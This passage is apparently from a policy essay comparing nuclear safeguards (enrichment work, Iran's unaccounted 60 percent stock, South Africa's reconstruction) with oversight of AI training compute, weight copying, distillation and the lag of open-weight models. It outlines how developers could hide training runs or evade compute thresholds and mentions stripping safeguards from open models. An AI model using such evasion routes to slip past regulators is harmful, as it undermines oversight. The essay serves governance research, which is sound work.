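| 60 percent | 20 percent | 49 kg | 62 SWU | 1 percent |

For the last row, the product weighs 27.8 kilograms, the tails 20.8 and the feed 48.6. Multiplying each mass by its value function and subtracting the feed term from the sum of the other two gives 48.8 + 17.3 − 3.9, or about 62 SWU.

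The early steps of enrichment take so much work because they remove most of the uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. Enrichment to 5 percent leaves 19, enrichment to 20 percent leaves 4, and enrichment to 60 percent leaves fewer than one.

Boyer and colleagues also arrive at 1,200 SWU for uranium that starts at 5 percent. They warn that a secret plant would be smaller and easier to hide if it started with reactor fuel. FAS estimates that stockpiled fuel would cut the time needed to reach bomb grade by more than 65 percent. An inspector who looked only at a country's centrifuges would therefore underestimate how quickly it could make a bomb.

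### Iran's missing stock

Iran had built up a large stock of uranium enriched up to 60 percent by the time Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) estimates the stock at 440.9 kilograms. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, and the agency estimated the rest from Iran's reports and the plants' past operation.

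If Iran left 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its tails, producing a stock of that size took about 55,000 SWU. A plant with 1,070 centrifuges, each performing 5 SWU a year, would need about ten years to do that. The same plant could enrich the whole stock to 90 percent in less than six weeks, because only about 560 SWU remain. This would yield about nine significant quantities. The IAEA considers the stock potentially enough for 10 bombs, according to the news agency JNS.

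The strikes destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's enrichment plants, but the uranium probably survived, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes. Iran would need only about a dozen centrifuges of the kind just described to finish enriching enough of it for one bomb in a year. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that Iran declared in 2025 and inspectors have never visited. In June 2026 the IAEA did not know exactly where the plant was.

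By November, the IAEA still could not establish where the enriched uranium was or what condition it was in. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) quotes a report of 13 November in which the agency said it had lost "continuity of knowledge" more than a year earlier, meaning the unbroken record that inspectors build from visits, seals and cameras. Iran had let inspectors into only one site, the Bushehr power station. Earlier in the year, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of the uranium.

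The IAEA has not concluded that Iran diverted the material, but it cannot rule that out. The agency calls its lack of information a "serious proliferation concern", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026).

If Iran readmits inspectors, they can still weigh the containers and measure the enrichment level. Finding all 440.9 kilograms would resolve most of the uncertainty about the old stock, though not about anything Iran produced in the meantime. If some were missing, inspectors would have to determine whether it was under rubble or in another building. In either case, the evidence would still exist after 17 months without inspections. In the same 17 months, a cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, could perform about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and counting the chips afterward would not reveal whether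 it had done so.

### What a training run leaves behind

A centrifuge that stands idle for a month performs no separative work, and its owner cannot recover that month later. The same is true of an idle chip and its computation. But a running centrifuge produces enriched uranium that an inspector can weigh, while a training run produces a file of model weights.

A model's weights store past compute, somewhat as enriched uranium stores separative work. A developer who spent 6 × 10^24 FLOP training a model on 10 trillion fragments of text needs 6 × 10^22, or 1 percent as much, to train it on another 100 billion. Going from 60 to 90 percent enrichment takes about the same share of the work needed to reach 90 percent. But that enrichment work always produces 90 percent enriched uranium, while nobody can reliably predict what the extra training will add to a model.

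Developers could use this stored compute to avoid regulation. Ansari lists several loopholes in compute thresholds, such as improving an existing model with a run too small to report. Another is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs so that it acquires part of the other's ability. Nuclear inspectors have a similar worry about a country buying enriched uranium and finishing the enrichment itself, but the sale would reduce the seller's stock.

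The balance equation stops working when an owner can copy the product. Suppose a company has one copy of a model and sends a copy to a customer. The company began with 1, added 0, removed 1 and still has 1, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 1 + 0 − 1 − 1, or −1. An inspector could seal the company's copy and still not know how many other copies exist.

### Counting chips and hours

Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can keep accounts of them. If an owner had 100,000 chips, received 20,000 and retired 5,000, there should be 115,000. If inspectors find 113,900, 1,100 are missing. Inspectors can read serial numbers instead of weighing a gas, so the count has none of the measurement error that affects uranium. The missing chips would matter because they could perform about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, more than the European threshold.

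Ansari compares a chip registry to nuclear material accountancy and thinks engineers could build one fairly soon. Fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023, which would make new chips easier to register. Chips already in use are a harder problem because they last for years. Large cloud companies typically depreciate their servers over five or six years, but a chip may keep working after its owner has written it off.

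Shavit expects older, untracked chips to matter less as newer ones improve. Until then, a developer with enough of the older chips could complete a forbidden training run without using a monitored chip, so his system could reliably detect only runs above a certain size.

Counting chips is more like counting centrifuges than weighing uranium, and inspectors have had trouble counting centrifuges. The IAEA lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021, and in its June 2026 report it could not give any figure for the number of centrifuges Iran had. A chip registry would have the same weakness if a government stopped reporting deliveries or made chips in a factory that inspectors could not enter.

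Even a complete count of chips would show only how much compute the owner could have used. To learn how much went into training, inspectors would also have to account for how the owner used the chips over time. An owner with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 8 percent of the total. To rule out a hidden run of that size, inspectors would need reliable records for more than 92 percent of the chip-hours. For a million chips, they would need records for more than 99 percent. A large uranium plant has the same problem, because a small error in a large total can hide a significant quantity.

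Cloud providers already log chip-hours for billing, along with the type of chip, the network connections and the power used. But a provider's records cover only its own customers, and a company that owns its chips may have no outside provider. Ansari reports that software trained on such data identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but only with cooperative users. Nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise a training run, and it works less well when customers split a run among several providers.

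Nvidia's H100 chip contains counters that record its operations. Engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's own software, so they offer little protection against a government that wants to cheat. Electricity meter readings are harder to dispute, but a climate simulation can use as much power as a training run. Ansari found no published study of how often power data would lead inspectors to mistake other work for AI training.

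Sastry and colleagues write that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". This is roughly true of the capacity of a known set of chips, but much less true of their past use. Ansari notes that none of the European, American and British policies on advanced AI established an independent technical check on developers' own compute figures.

### Reconstructing the past

South Africa shows how much inspectors can learn about enrichment from before they arrived. Its pilot plant at Valindaba began producing highly enriched uranium in the late 1970s and closed in 1990. The government dismantled its bombs, joined the NPT in 1991 and declared its nuclear material. IAEA inspectors, none of whom had watched the plant operate, then had to judge whether the declaration was complete.

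IAEA inspectors studied years of operating records from the South African enrichment plant, interviewed staff and compared the uranium-235 that entered the plant with the amount in the product and tails. At first the figures did not match. After further work, and after President de Klerk publicly acknowledged the weapons program in 1993, the IAEA concluded that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with South Africa's declaration, given the uncertainty in old data.

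The tails are especially useful for this work, which researchers call "nuclear archaeology". Suppose an inspector finds 6,035 kilograms of tails with 0.3 percent uranium-235, left over from enriching natural uranium. If the plant enriched uranium to 90 percent, its product must have contained about 25 kilograms of uranium-235. If it made 5 percent reactor fuel, the product contained about 29 kilograms. A country that declared only 15 kilograms of uranium-235 in its product would have to explain the difference.

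The method is not exact. If the true level in the tails were 0.31 percent, the estimate for 90 percent uranium would fall by a little over 2 percent. In a program that had produced 500 kilograms of uranium-235, that error would be about 12 kilograms, or half a significant quantity. An operator might also hide tails, but it would have to hide tonnes of them for each bomb and still produce records that fit what remained.

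A training run leaves no equivalent of enrichment tails. The chips' owner soon overwrites their memory with other work. Electricity bills, invoices and the finished weights may remain, but they are much less informative than tails. An inspector could see from the weights file that a model had 100 billion weights, but not whether the developer had trained it on 1 trillion fragments of text, which would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 10 trillion, which would take 6 × 10^24. The model's test scores might narrow the range, though a developer with better algorithms would need less compute for the same scores.

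Shavit's training transcripts would substitute for this missing evidence, but developers would have to start keeping them before the run. The owner would have to match each saved snapshot to a transcript and show that no other valid transcript could have produced the same weights. Otherwise the owner could invent a permitted run to explain a forbidden one. Cryptographic proofs for a whole run would take too much computing, so he suggests that inspectors and the owner repeat parts of the training on a cluster they both trust.

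No one has yet developed an efficient, provably secure version of this check. It would also cover only a short period, because Shavit aims to detect violations from the previous few months. If governments agreed on such a system in 2028, it could not settle a dispute about training in 2026. By contrast, South Africa's 1991 declaration let inspectors examine more than a decade of earlier production.

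A cooperative developer could still help inspectors a good deal. Companies often keep intermediate versions of a model and detailed logs so that they can resume a run after a fault. An inspector could use those files to repeat short stretches of the run and check that the results matched. South Africa also cooperated, because it wanted other governments to believe that it had given up the bomb. The important difference is that an uncooperative owner could delete every log from a data center with far less effort than it would take to remove thousands of tonnes of depleted uranium.

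### Compute at every use

The comparison is less discouraging for AI oversight once a model is in use. A finished bomb made from highly enriched uranium needs no further enrichment. Some designs contain tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays and needs regular replacement, but closing every enrichment plant would not disarm a country that already had bombs. A model, by contrast, needs chips every time someone runs it, and in this respect it is more like a power station, which stops without new fuel.

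Running a trained model can use as much compute as training it. If a developer used 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model with 100 billion weights, generating 30 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each would take the same amount. A service that gives a billion answers a day would use that much in a month.

Restricting chips would therefore limit how many copies of a model could run at once. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, one chip could in principle produce 2,000 tokens a second with this model, enough for 40 copies producing 50 tokens a second each. At that rate, 10 chips could run up to 400 copies, and 10,000 chips could run up to 400,000. Real systems often produce fewer tokens, because moving weights in and out of memory also takes time.

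Governments could use this need for chips in several ways. A cloud provider can already suspend a customer's account, although the customer may move to a provider in another country or buy its own chips. Ansari also describes a proposed licensing system in which a chip would fall to 1 percent of its normal performance if its license expired, making it almost useless for training new models or running existing ones. Many countries would object to giving a foreign government that power over their data centers, and the system would not affect chips that companies had already bought.

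Shavit points out that copied weights can run on consumer graphics chips, because inference requires much less communication between chips than training does. He rejects enforcement on consumer chips because it would mean monitoring personal computers. So a limit on chips would do little to stop a criminal who needs one copy of a model to answer a few dangerous questions, but it would do more to hinder a government that wanted hundreds of thousands of copies for research or cyberattacks.

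Inference also makes chip-hours harder to account for. Much of reinforcement learning consists of running the model, and an owner could record that work as ordinary service to customers.

### Tests that could settle it

Sastry and colleagues suggest pilot studies of compute monitoring and cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites. A similar trial for AI could use a large working cluster. One team would hide a training run among declared jobs, and another would search for it with access to the chips, billing records and power data. The hiding team would need the skill and budget of a government for the result to mean much. If the searchers could regularly account for more than 92 percent of the chip-hours on a 100,000-chip cluster, with few false alarms, a treaty threshold of 10^26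 FLOP would be enforceable there.

A second trial could test claims about past training. A developer would choose several models it trained years ago and let outsiders estimate the compute used from the surviving records, without seeing the developer's own figures. If the estimates came within a few percent, past training would be easier to reconstruct than the lack of any equivalent to uranium tails suggests. If they were off by a factor of three, agreements would have to start with a fresh count of chips and accept that nobody could verify earlier runs.

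For inference, researchers would need to measure each year the smallest set of chips on which a model can carry out a given dangerous task. Control of data centers would remain useful as long as the task required thousands of chips. If a few consumer graphics chips were enough, someone could carry out the task outside a data center, and an inspector who counted every data center chip would miss the hardware used.

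## Whether control of production matters once a model exists

A person who wants to run a dangerous model can copy its weights instead of training it. Every kilogram of highly enriched uranium (HEU), by contrast, takes separative work to produce, so governments that control the enrichment plants and guard the existing stock control nearly the whole supply. Governments that control training compute can influence who trains a model, but they have little say over who obtains a copy afterward.

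### Recovering uranium and recalling weights

A kilogram of highly enriched uranium (HEU) has one location and one holder. If a thief takes it, the owner no longer has it, and inspectors may notice the loss. Governments can also remove it for good. In 1994 the United States, with the Kazakh government's agreement, flew about 600 kilograms of HEU out of a factory in Kazakhstan, so nobody could later steal or buy it there. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of HEU from its weapons program, and American power stations used the result as fuel.

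A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a 200-gigabyte file. A drive that writes one gigabyte per second can copy it in less than four minutes, and the original stays where it was. If the developer has published the file, officials can ask websites to take it down but cannot find out how many people already have it.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it. Users can also remove its safeguards. This loss of control is part of what attracts legitimate users, who can keep their data on their own machines and depend on a model that no provider can change or discontinue. AISI needs access to weights for some of its own safety research.

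### Four ways an ability spreads

An ability can spread beyond its first developer in four ways. They differ in how much the recipient still has to do.

| Route | What the recipient gets | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | All the weights | Chips to run the model |
| Theft | All the weights | Access to the developer's systems, and chips to run the model |
| Distillation | Part of another model's ability | A model of its own, and chips to train it |
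| Independent rediscovery | A model of similar ability | Researchers, data, and chips for a full training run |

Developers choose whether to release their models' weights. Horowitz and Kahn, writing in AI Frontiers, note that companies have a commercial reason to make their models widely available. Companies can do this by selling access without publishing the weights, but some publish them anyway. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported in November 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and the French company Mistral had released the weights of Large 4. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research, but Moonshot had aimed the model partly at finance, so the result is weak evidence of its general ability.

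A government could forbid such releases within its own territory. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would not have bound Moonshot or Mistral.

Companies often distill their own models, using the outputs to train cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude without permission. Anthropic said they had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September a joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), accused six companies. It said distillation was the core of their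 development strategy and significantly shortened their development time.

China's commerce ministry denied this and said the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) mentions one such claim, that the American company Thinking Machines used outputs from an earlier Kimi model to train its own. It also explains that developers can block suspicious accounts but cannot stop distillation entirely, because foreign companies have also bought records of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts.

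Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and a count of exchanges does not measure how much ability passed from one model to another. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would produce 16 billion tokens, or 0.16 percent of a 10-trillion-token training set. The companies therefore still needed many chips to train their own models, mostly on other material.

Distillation may also transfer some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* conjectures that this may be why an earlier Moonshot model did much worse than the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic instead emphasizes the danger that a distilled model will acquire harmful abilities without the original's safeguards.

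Theft has left the least public evidence. Copying a weights file leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice, and a developer that does notice has little reason to announce it. The best-known case is a leak in March 2023, when someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began offering them to approved researchers. Sastry and colleagues conclude that developers need strong cybersecurity.

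The last route is for other developers to reach the same ability with their own training run, which takes less compute each year as algorithms improve. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepSeek's V3, released 21 months later, scored higher on Epoch AI's general index of ability after 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth as much. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP lies between these two figures. In January 2026 another open model, Kimi K2.5, came within two points of GPT-5 with less than a tenth of the estimated compute, although Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

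The US agencies say that DeepSeek used distillation to train V3 and that Moonshot distilled American models too, so neither model is a clear example of independent rediscovery. Better algorithms and distillation probably both contributed. A developer can make distillation harder by restricting access to its own model, but it can do nothing about a rival's better algorithms.

### What Khan's customers still lacked

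The closest nuclear parallel to a copied model is the spread of centrifuge designs through Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. After India's nuclear test in 1974, Khan copied blueprints at Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium where he worked. According to Wood and colleagues, he returned to Pakistan and used the designs and his business contacts in Europe to build the plant that enriched uranium for the country's first bomb. He later sold old Pakistani parts and blueprints on the black market.

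Blueprints are as easy to copy as weights, but Khan's customers made slow progress with them. Iran received its first blueprints and components in 1987 and began testing its first complete cascade, of 164 machines, in April 2006. At 5 SWU per machine per year, that cascade would have needed more than six years to produce one significant quantity. Libya also bought from Khan but never got as far as Iran. The United Kingdom and the United States persuaded it to dismantle its program, and most of the equipment went to the US.

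Iraq turned down Khan's offer because it suspected a trap. Its own centrifuge program began in 1987 and floundered until several disaffected German engineers helped. They knew things the drawings did not convey. By January 1991, Iraq had built and tested a modified version of an old Urenco machine.

Sastry and colleagues cite R. Scott Kemp and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley for the finding that design information is often not enough to produce a weapon. A country also needs factories, special materials and tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. For example, a machinist may know from experience when a rotor is slightly out of balance without being able to explain how to correct it. Each of these needs gives other governments something to restrict or watch.

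Politics also slowed Iran down. It suspended enrichment in late 2003 during negotiations and resumed in January 2006, so technical difficulty does not explain all of the 19 years between the first blueprints and the first full cascade. The designs eventually worked, in Pakistan and then in Iran. Khan's case shows that a recipient can need many years to turn a copied design into a working plant, but not that it will fail.

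Someone with moderate skill in machine learning can download and run published weights without years of work. A weights file is a finished product, so it is more like enriched uranium than centrifuge drawings. The AI equivalent of Khan's blueprints would be a leaked description of how a company trains its models. A rival that obtained one would still need the chips, the data and engineers who could keep a large training run from failing.

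Tacit knowledge may still protect against some misuse after a model is released. A model can explain a laboratory procedure, but the user has to carry it out, and practical skill is hard to replace. Unlike a blueprint, though, a model can help when the user describes what went wrong. A cyberattack leaves much less for the user to do. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated company network. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model completed the whole 32-step attack by itself in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a path for the attack, so a real company should be harder to break into.

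### How far open models lag

Advocates of compute oversight can reply that most of the best models are closed. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba that month, none with published weights. According to Mozilla, the four highest-scoring models on a widely used index as of September 1 were closed and the next four were open. If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, governments have some time before anyone can download a model with that ability.

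Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best models of any kind by about four months on average between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher than that of the model it was catching up with. Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap because open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot train on, and because the leading companies do not always release their best models.

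In AISI's separate tests of cyber skills, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June 2026, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models that were four months older. On simulated networks it matched a model that was almost seven months older, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than tasks. In 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI also warns that its results don't predict whether open models will reproduce the unusually large gains that two closed models made in April 2026.

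*How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post analyzing 17 benchmarks, instead measured how long open models took to match a given score, such as 50 percent, after a closed model first reached it. The recent gap was about 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The post suggests that developers of open models train on public tests or very similar material. Part of the difference may also come from hosting errors, which can lower open models' scores on private tests, because testers often run these models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret.

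The lag also varies with the skill tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test in which models look at photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

Individual open models can arrive much sooner than the average lag suggests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because a month had passed without a better open model. If a new open leader appeared every 120 days and was 64 days behind on arrival, the lag would range from 64 to 184 days. It would average 124 days, or about four months, but each release would come with only about two months' warning.

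The same lag can also mean a larger or smaller difference in ability, depending on how fast models improve. Mozilla used measurements of the length of task a model can complete, in human working time. If that length doubles every *d* months among closed models, and open models lag by *L* months, the best closed model handles tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long as the best open one. Mozilla's figures are a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, which give a ratio of 1.74. If the length doubled every four months instead, the same lag would give a ratio of 2.1.

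These studies disagree about whether the lag is shrinking or growing. AISI found that it had narrowed on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's average had grown from three months to four, and the LessWrong analysis also found a growing gap since January 2025. Mozilla estimates that task length has doubled every 3.9 months among open models, faster than among closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This extrapolation rests on a short series of models, so a single strong release on either side could change it.

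### What a regulator could do in four months

Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on compute may determine when an ability becomes available, and to whom, rather than whether it ever does. AISI similarly describes the lag as time for network defenders to prepare. Gibbons, who criticizes comparing AI to nuclear weapons, also wants to give the US government time to deal with threats from advanced AI.

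Suppose a company releases a closed model on January 1 that can find and exploit a common type of software flaw, and an open model can do the same by May 1. Testing need not take much of those four months, since UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its launch. Regulators could then ask the company to give early access to software makers and operators of power grids or hospitals, so they could search their own systems for such flaws. Anthropic already restricts one version of its newest model to organizations it has verified, as TecAdmin notes. The software makers would write fixes, and thousands of organizations would have to install them.

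Installation is likely to be the slowest step. Suppose the corrections are ready *r* days after the closed model appears, and half of the remaining vulnerable systems install them every *h* days. If the open model arrives after *L* days, the share of systems still vulnerable is 2^(−(*L* − *r*)/*h*). The following table uses illustrative values of 60 days for *r* and 30 days for *h*.

| Lag | Days left for installation | Systems still exposed |
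|---|---|---|
| 64 days | 4 | 91 percent |
| 120 days | 60 | 25 percent |
| 180 days | 120 | 6 percent |
| 210 days | 150 | 3 percent |

On these assumptions, a regulator who planned for the average four-month lag and then faced a release like Kimi K3.1 Pro would find nine in ten systems unprotected. But two more months would reduce the exposed share from a quarter to about a sixteenth.

Oversight of training could provide some of those additional months. A developer usually has a model for some time before releasing it, and Raschka points out that companies' private models may have reached the scores he compares before their released models did. If a rule required the developer to report a large run and test the model while it was still private, officials would know sooner what to prepare for, and defenders could begin before January 1. In this example, control of production would help even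 though it would not stop the later copy.

Four months is too short for many other measures. A legislature can rarely pass a law in that time, so officials would have to rely on powers they already had. New protections against disease take longer still. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, received emergency authorization about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. The chip mechanisms Ansari examined would take years to develop and install. If a model made it much easier to produce a dangerous pathogen, a four-month lag would mostly help governments carry out plans they had already made, such as tighter screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

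A regulator might also use the lag to persuade the next developer not to publish its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on July 16 and planned to release the weights by July 27. The British and American assessment came out on July 23. If it had revealed an unacceptable danger, the two governments would have had four days to persuade a Chinese company to change its plans, and neither institute had authority over the company. The Chinese government could have intervened, which is one reason an agreement on releases would need China.

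The value of the delay also depends on the kind of threat. In a contest between attackers and defenders, defenders who always have a better model may keep their advantage even if the attackers' model improves every month. For a task of fixed difficulty, such as explaining how to make a particular toxin, a better closed model offers no protection once an open one is good enough. The danger also continues after defenders have had their four months, because a published model can still be used to attack any hospital or small company that has not installed the fixes two years later.

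Nuclear delays were usually much longer. Iran's 19 years gave other governments time to discover the program, negotiate and impose sanctions, but they did not end it. A government that gained only four months against a proliferator would hardly have had time to start negotiations. Software makers can act faster than diplomats, so a short delay is more useful against a cyberattack than it would have been against a centrifuge program.

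### Which lag would decide the question

General indexes are a poor guide to whether controls give a country enough time to prepare, because countries prepare against particular dangers. Researchers would again need secret tests of specific tasks, such as breaking into a realistic defended network. For each task, they would measure the time from when a developer's internal tests first showed that a model could do it to when someone could do it with a downloadable model, after removing the safeguards, at a cost that a plausible attacker could afford. Price is unlikely to add much delay. In AISI's tests, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with a leading closed model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than a dollar with another open model.

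The calculation would also have to include tasks that no open model can yet perform. If open models had matched six of ten closed-model abilities after an average of four months and had not matched the other four after a year, the average lag for all ten would already be more than seven months. Counting only the six would understate the controls' usefulness. The LessWrong analysis avoids part of this problem by assigning each gap to the date when it closed, which allows a fair comparison with earlier years. But this method covers only gaps that have closed, while a regulator needs to know how long open models will take to match the newest ability.

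Researchers would then compare the shortest lags, not the average, with the time needed to prepare. If the shortest lag on cyber tasks stayed above six months and most systems could install security fixes within five, oversight of training would protect most potential victims even if every model eventually became public. If open models regularly caught up within two months, governments would gain more from protecting weights against theft, negotiating over releases and improving defenses in advance. For biological threats, the lag might have to exceed a year for oversight of training to offer the same protection.

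Even a long lag would not prove that chip controls caused it. Raschka found that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it appeared on December 1. That was almost three times the lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, although export controls restrict Moonshot's access to chips and not Amazon's. The comparison involves only one model from each country, but it suggests that the lag depends heavily on which companies choose to publish their best work.

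A better test would compare the same developers before and after a change in the rules. If the United States tightened its chip controls and Chinese open models fell further behind while American open models did not, the controls would probably be part of the reason. If the Chinese models instead fell behind only after American companies had made distillation harder, controlling access to finished models would be delaying Chinese developers more than controlling the chips used for training.

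## Whether the facilities are becoming harder to see

Inspectors can only count chips or centrifuges in buildings they know about. Enrichment plants became much easier to overlook when centrifuges replaced gaseous diffusion, because a plant that could enrich enough uranium for a bomb every year no longer needed a huge building or its own power station. The largest AI data centers, by contrast, have grown, and anyone can follow their construction on commercial satellite images. But the progress that lets developers train larger models also lets them match the performance of older models in much smaller data centers.

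### From Oak Ridge to a school cafeteria

The United States built the K-25 gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge during the Second World War. The Department of Energy's official history, *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, describes 54 connected four-story buildings in a U shape almost half a mile long. They contained 2,892 diffusion stages. The plant employed 12,000 people, and the power station beside it was the largest of its type yet built.

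Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* quotes a comparison by R. Scott Kemp, who studies the spread of centrifuges. According to Kemp, the Oak Ridge plant enclosed 44 acres under a single roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, he says, a few dozen technicians and a handful of engineers could build a centrifuge plant that would enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. Similarly, Habib writes that a plant with about 1,000 Pakistani P-2 centrifuges would cover roughly 500 square meters and draw about 200 kilowatts.

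The comparison with Detroit is probably exaggerated. The American Physical Society's *Kilowatts to Kilotons* reports that by mid-1945 transmission lines could supply the whole Oak Ridge complex with up to 310 megawatts (MW), of which 200 MW was for another plant that separated isotopes with magnets. K-25's own power station could add about 240 MW. Detroit had a little over 1 percent of the US population, so an average share of the country's electricity would have been about 300 MW. Three times that is about 900 MW, far more than Oak Ridge's lines and K-25's power station could supply together.

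Kemp's comparison is also between a plant built for many bombs and a plant built for one. Laughter puts K-25's capacity at the end of the war at about 100,000 separative work units (SWU) a year. One significant quantity of uranium-235 at 90 percent enrichment takes about 5,400 SWU, so that was enough for 18 or 19 a year. K-25 covered 44 acres, or about 178,000 square meters, which is 356 times the area of Habib's plant. Per unit of output, its area was about 19 times as large. Centrifuges still made plants much smaller, but much of the contrast comes from how many bombs the Americans wanted.

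### A tenth or a fiftieth of the electricity

Sources disagree about how much electricity centrifuges save. FAS says a centrifuge plant might use as little as a tenth of the power of a diffusion plant, while Boyer (2014), in *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, says a fiftieth. Much of the difference comes from the type of centrifuge.

According to the World Nuclear Association, diffusion uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per SWU and modern centrifuges use 40 to 50. The P-2, an older centrifuge, draws 200 watts, or about 1,750 kWh a year, and performs 5 SWU in that time. It therefore uses 350 kWh per SWU, about a seventh as much as diffusion. The following table applies these figures to a plant that produces one significant quantity a year.

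| Method | Electricity per SWU | Average power for 5,400 SWU a year | Compared with diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 2,500 kWh | 1,540 kW | 1 |
| P-2 centrifuges | 350 kWh | 216 kW | 1/7 |
| Modern centrifuges | 50 kWh | 31 kW | 1/50 |

A tenth is therefore a reasonable estimate for the fairly simple machines that a country with a new program is more likely to have, while a fiftieth applies to the best commercial plants.

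French experience supports the figure of 2,500 kWh per SWU for diffusion. At that rate, the Georges Besse plant, which had a capacity of 10.8 million SWU a year, would have needed an average of 3.1 gigawatts (GW). La Radioactivité's *The first enrichment process, a large consumer of electricity* says the plant needed three to four units of the neighboring nuclear power station when it ran at full capacity. Each unit produces about 0.9 GW, for a total of about 2.7 to 3.6 GW. The centrifuge plant that replaced it has a capacity of 7.5 million SWU a year and, at 50 kWh per SWU, would need only about 43 MW.

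The average of 1.5 MW in the table's first row is not much for a factory, so electricity alone does not explain why diffusion plants were so conspicuous. They also needed thousands of stages in series to reach weapons grade, even if the owner wanted only a little uranium. A centrifuge plant needs far fewer stages, and its owner can start small and add machines later.

A diffusion plant could also escape notice if it was small enough. Argentina built one at Pilcaniyeu in secret and announced it in 1983. Laughter lists its capacity as 20,000 SWU a year, enough for three or four significant quantities. Such concealment was the exception until centrifuges made it normal. FAS writes that a secret centrifuge plant would have no features that easily distinguished it from any large light-industry site.

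### Work, energy and time

The same relation determines the power supply of an enrichment plant and a data center:

average power = work required × energy per unit of work / time

The starting material, the product and the tails determine how many separative work units (SWU) enrichment takes. Halving the energy per SWU therefore halves the power needed to enrich one bomb's worth of uranium in a year. Better centrifuges also do more work per machine, which reduces the floor area.

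Plant owners did not use these savings to enrich much more uranium, because reactors only need so much fuel. World capacity grew only 10 percent, from 55.7 million SWU a year in 2009 (Laughter) to 61.5 million in 2022 (World Nuclear Association). If all the world's plants used 50 kWh per SWU, together they would draw about 350 MW, less than a single large AI data center now draws.

For AI training, the work is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP). Suppose a developer wants to complete 10^26 FLOP, the size at which California's law begins to apply, in 100 days. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform just under 10^15 operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. Large runs typically achieve only part of the maximum, and at 40 percent each chip sustains about 4 × 10^14. The developer needs

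10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 million seconds) = about 29,000 chips

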